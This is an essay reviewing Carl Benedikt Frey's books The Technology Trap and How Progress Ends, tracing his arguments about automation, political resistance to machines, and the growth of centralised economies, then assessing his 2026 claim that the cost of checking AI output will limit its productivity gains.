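*The Technology Trap* depends on a distinction between technologies that replace workers and those that enable them. A replacing technology does the task itself, so the worker's skill loses its value. An enabling technology makes people better at work they still do. Tech Human's review of the book gives the example of an office laptop with an internet connection.

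Workers have good reason to fight technologies that replace them, but little reason to fight enabling ones. For most of history, Frey argues, rulers feared riots more than they wanted extra output, so they often blocked machines that threatened people's livelihoods. A society that blocks such machines avoids the disruption but loses the long-run gains, and Frey calls this a technology trap. Rome is a partly different case. According to the online review *Book review: The Technology Trap*, it had capable engineers, but its slave economy held back industrialisation.

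### The stocking frame

Frey and Osborne had already sketched the history in their 2013 study, beginning with William Lee. Lee invented a frame that knitted stockings in 1589 and took it to London, hoping Elizabeth I would grant him a patent. The queen refused because she thought the machine would put her subjects out of work and make them beggars. Frey and Osborne suspected that the hosiers' guild, which feared for its members' trade, was behind the refusal. Lee took the invention to France and died there.

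By the eighteenth century, the British government had changed sides. In 1769 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, as Justin Nogarede recounts in *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review for the European centre-left think tank FEPS. After riots in Lancashire in 1779, a local resolution set out the new reasoning that if Britain destroyed its cotton machines, they would go to another country and British trade would suffer.

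In 1811 the Luddites began breaking stocking frames, the descendants of Lee's machine, in Nottinghamshire. The unrest spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The government sent 12,000 troops, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January.

Frey attributes the change mainly to a shift in political power. Merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament, the guilds had lost it, and competition with other states meant Britain had more to lose by blocking machines. Workers on the Continent and in China could still block them, which Frey thinks helps explain why those places industrialised later.

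The stocking frame is a better example of the government's change in attitude than of machines replacing workers. Nottinghamshire knitters had worked on frames for generations, and many of their complaints in 1811 were about wage cuts and employers who flooded the market with shoddy stockings. The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, are a clearer case of skilled workers fighting a machine that did their job.

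### Seventy years of waiting

British workers waited a long time to share in the gains. Frey relies on the economic historian Robert Allen's calculation that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Frey writes that the losers "did not live to see the day of the great enrichment". The Luddites were therefore right about their own interests, although their defeat made their great-grandchildren much richer.

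Workers did better in the twentieth century. Electricity and mass production created well-paid factory jobs for people with little schooling, and incomes became more equal. Frey calls this period the Great Leveling. Then computers took over much of the routine work that had supported the middle class. According to City Journal's review of *The Technology Trap*, Frey thinks recent decades resemble the early nineteenth century more than the twentieth.

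The political situation is different today, though, because people who lose from automation can vote. If there are enough of them, they may elect governments that block it. Frey's work on robots and the 2016 election is relevant to this danger. He therefore wants to compensate the losers with measures such as wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job.

### What reviewers made of the first book

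Economic historians took the book seriously. Joel Mokyr, later a Nobel laureate, called it "an important book that economic historians should read" in a seven-page review in the *Journal of Economic History*. Alexander Field, on the Economic History Association's website, found it "important and timely" and could imagine assigning it to students. Frey quotes both reviews on his page for the book, and authors' pages usually include praise and leave out objections.

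Other reviewers objected to how Frey treats the recent past. Liam Kennedy, reviewing *The Technology Trap* for the LSE, complained that Frey says little about politics since the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut taxes and unions lost members. John Judis made a similar case in his review of the book for The National Interest. He read Frey as claiming that automation is the main source of growing American inequality, and argued that it had other causes too.

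This is a serious objection. Every rich country bought computers, but inequality rose much more in some than in others, so computers alone cannot explain the difference. It is also odd for Frey to neglect politics here, because his explanation of the Industrial Revolution is political throughout.

The distinction between replacing and enabling technologies is also not clear-cut, because a technology that enables some workers can hurt others. Uber's app, for example, enabled new drivers but cut the pay of existing ones. This makes it hard to predict who will resist a technology just by asking whether it replaces anyone.

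### Exploring and scaling

*How Progress Ends* covers a thousand years and many more countries. Its main claim is that decentralised systems are good at finding new technologies, while central bureaucracies can be good at producing them in quantity. To find a new technology, people have to try many things that will mostly fail, because nobody knows in advance which will work. In a decentralised system, an inventor turned down by one backer can go to another. Once people know what works, the problem is to build a lot of it. Frey writes, "Innovation demands breaking rules, but efficient execution relies on following them."

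A country therefore needs different institutions at different times. A country that is behind can grow quickly by copying others, and strong central management helps. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy, and the officials and companies that did well under the old arrangements have an interest in defending them, so growth stalls.

The starkest example is the Soviet Union, which Frey covers in a chapter called "Growth with Gulags". Steelmaking was already well understood by the 1930s, so Soviet planners could model the works at Magnitogorsk on an American plant in Gary, Indiana, and force people and money into the project on an enormous scale. Central planning brought heavy investment in industry and education, but it also caused terrible human suffering.

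The same system was bad at finding new technologies. A factory manager with a monthly quota lost output if he stopped the line to try a new method, and no rival firm could enter the market and prove him wrong. In the late 1960s, the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. That was a sensible way to catch up, but Soviet computers would stay behind IBM's for as long as they were copies.

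George Gilder, an American technology writer and free-market advocate, disputes the first half of this story. In *Freedom and the Future*, in the *Claremont Review of Books*, he argues that Frey has accepted growth figures that the Communist Party mostly invented. He would rather measure how long a typical worker had to work to buy things, and he thinks much of the growth was spurious because people got neither decent housing nor nutritious food.

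Gilder is right to distrust the official figures. In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin estimated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, while official statistics showed about ninetyfold growth. But the economy still grew by their estimate, and its growth slowed badly from the 1970s, as Frey's theory would predict. Gilder's point about living standards is stronger, because a steelworks can raise national income without making anyone's life better.

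### China and the United States

Frey thinks that today's two leading powers are both moving in the wrong direction. China's rise began when the state loosened its control of the economy. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping's government set up special economic zones along the coast, modelled on Hong Kong. After 1993 the government cut 43 per cent of the jobs in state-owned enterprises, about 33 million, and told the workers to look for work in private firms. Urban private employment rose from 11 million in 1992 to 79 million in 2007.

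Since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, the Communist Party has tightened its control again. More than 70 per cent of private companies now have a party cell, and the party has bought "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. If Frey is right, this is a particularly bad time for China to tighten control, because it is running out of things to copy.

In the United States, Frey blames established companies and the rules that protect them. He also wrote in *The Economist* in May 2025 against protecting American business from competition, under the headline "Want to destroy American business? Protect it". The jury of the Lionel Gelber Prize, a Canadian award for books on international affairs, said in its summary that a few organisations dominate technology in both countries, which could hold back innovation.

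Frey's theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Growth in a centralised country can be attributed to catching up, and stagnation to having reached the frontier. Testing the theory would require measuring a country's distance from the frontier in each industry before looking at its growth. China now leads in some industries and trails in others, so the theory implies that looser control would suit the industries where it leads, while tighter control might still work in the others.

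### Reviews and prizes

Reviews of *How Progress Ends* were mostly warm. Barry Eichengreen, in *Foreign Affairs*, called it a "sweeping survey" of a millennium of growth and stagnation. Marc Levinson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it might unsettle both free marketeers and die-hard central planners, which is fair, since Frey thinks each group is right about a different stage of growth. Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* called it an "important book" and chose it as one of his best of the year. Frey's page for the book collects these comments and an endorsement from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the AI business at Microsoft, one of the large incumbents Frey worries about.

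Besides Gilder, the main critics asked what Frey means by progress. FEPS's *No guide for the future* praised the economic history but objected that much of the growth came from greed and exploitation, including enslaved labour. Jeremy Ray Jewell, in an *Arts Fuse* review, would rather ask whether progress "bends" towards or away from justice. Neither criticism refutes Frey's explanation of why growth stops. They matter more for his advice, because a country that follows it could grow quickly and still treat its workers badly, as *The Technology Trap* describes Britain doing.

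| Book | Honour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Technology Trap* | Richard A. Lester Prize, Princeton University | Won |
| *The Technology Trap* | *Financial Times* best books of 2019 | Selected |
| *How Progress Ends* | 2026 PROSE Award in Economics, Association of American Publishers | Won |
| *How Progress Ends* | 2025 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year | Shortlisted |
| *How Progress Ends* | 2026 Lionel Gelber Prize | Shortlisted |
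| *How Progress Ends* | *Financial Times* best books of 2025 | Selected |

The Oxford Martin School lists most of these in the same terms. The OII misstated one of them in its 2023 press release on Frey's appointment, writing that *The Technology Trap* "was awarded Financial Times Book of the year 2019". The book was one of many that the newspaper's writers chose as the best of the year, and John Thornhill listed it among the technology titles. The *Financial Times* business book prize for 2019 went to Caroline Criado Perez for *Invisible Women*.

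### From weak AI to costly checking

In *How Progress Ends*, Frey already doubted that AI would rescue economic growth. According to Gilder, one reason was that language models could not handle unfamiliar problems. Frey cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a machine can learn a new skill from a few examples. Language models grew ten-thousandfold over the next five years but still scored close to zero, with GPT-4o at about 5 per cent.

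That evidence was out of date before the book came out. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on the same test, and 88 per cent with much more computing power.

Frey's newer argument appears in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, published in May 2026. He accepts that AI often writes and codes quite well, but argues that someone has to check the result. Computers gave people a faster way to calculate and find information (a spreadsheet "did not invent arithmetic"), whereas AI produces the work itself. Its mistakes can look just like good work, so anyone who has to answer for the outcome needs to check it with the same expertise that the AI was supposed to replace.

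He calls this cost the verification tax. It can be written as a small sum. Suppose a job used to take one hour, AI saves a share *d* of that hour, and prompting and checking add back a share *c*. Then:

new time = 1 − d + c

The worker gains only if *d* is larger than *c*. Frey gives an example on each side:

- Customer-support agents with an AI assistant became about 14 per cent more productive on average. That corresponds to a net saving of roughly 12 per cent of their time. Novices gained most, and their standard tasks made the answers easy to judge.
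- Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI tools, so *c* was larger than *d*. Much of their time went on prompting, waiting and reviewing.

The programmers used tools from early 2025, which were outdated by the time Frey cited the second result, so it is poor evidence about AI in 2026. His legal example is more recent. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had to answer for a court filing in which the opposing lawyers had found invented citations.

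Frey expects the tax to rise as AI systems act on their own, because a mistaken payment or a deleted database does more harm than a bad paragraph. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts and so run out of people who know enough to check the AI's work. This is in tension with the 2024 reappraisal, in which he and Osborne expected AI to let less skilled people do more skilled work. Novices can do that in customer support, where a bad answer is easy to spot, but in a law firm they are the least able to spot errors.

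Frey's remedy is close to the argument of *How Progress Ends*. He wants audit trails, clear standards of due diligence and rules like that of a Texas judge who makes lawyers certify that they have checked anything an AI drafted. These are bureaucratic tools for scaling up an existing technology, and he thinks institutions will take much longer to build them than AI companies take to release models. He was still making the broader case in November 2026, in a MoneyWeek interview headlined "Don't expect AI to work miracles".

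### How large would the gains have to be?

The verification tax makes AI's gains smaller than they first appear, but they may still be as large as those from computers, which were not enormous. US output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, against about 1.5 per cent in the two decades before. Over ten years, that extra growth comes to about 16 per cent more output per hour. AI could match it with a net saving of about 14 per cent of working time across the economy, slightly more than the customer-support agents saved.

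Frey's forecast depends on how much of the economy resembles customer support. He may well be right that most of it does not, since nurses and builders spend little of their day producing text, and much office work is hard to check. But he does not estimate how much does, and he would need that figure to support the comparison with computers.

Some people expect far more. The AI company Anthropic has published scenarios in which the US economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, a December 2026 post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compares the highest figure with China's long boom. The 15.4 per cent scenario also has 12 per cent unemployment, and 18 per cent among people who do cognitive work. The post is sceptical, arguing that growth depends on whether AI meets people's needs as well as on how much it can produce.

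The best argument for the high numbers is that AI could speed up invention. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that AI may help create new ideas as well as automate existing work. Frey's calculation covers only the time AI saves on work people already do. If AI produced better drugs or cheaper energy, output could grow even if lawyers still had to read every draft.

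Checking may also become easier. Software can already verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, and programmers run automatic tests on code. People still have to decide whether the proof or test addresses the right question, but that can take much less time than redoing the work. Frey's argument is strongest where no such test exists, such as in deciding whether a merger is wise or a patient needs surgery.

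Aghion and his co-authors also give Frey some support. In their model, growth can remain slow even when machines do most tasks, because essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back everything else. Human checking could be one of those tasks. A new drug also has to be tested on patients, which takes years however quickly an AI designed the molecule.

The productivity figures so far are closer to Frey's view. He cited growth of 1.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, and only 0.2 per cent on a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. The two figures are less comparable than he suggests, because the first is one quarter's growth at an annual rate and the second covers a whole year. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than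 a year earlier. That is well below the 3 per cent of the computer boom, but computers were slow to raise productivity too. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the surge began about eight years later.
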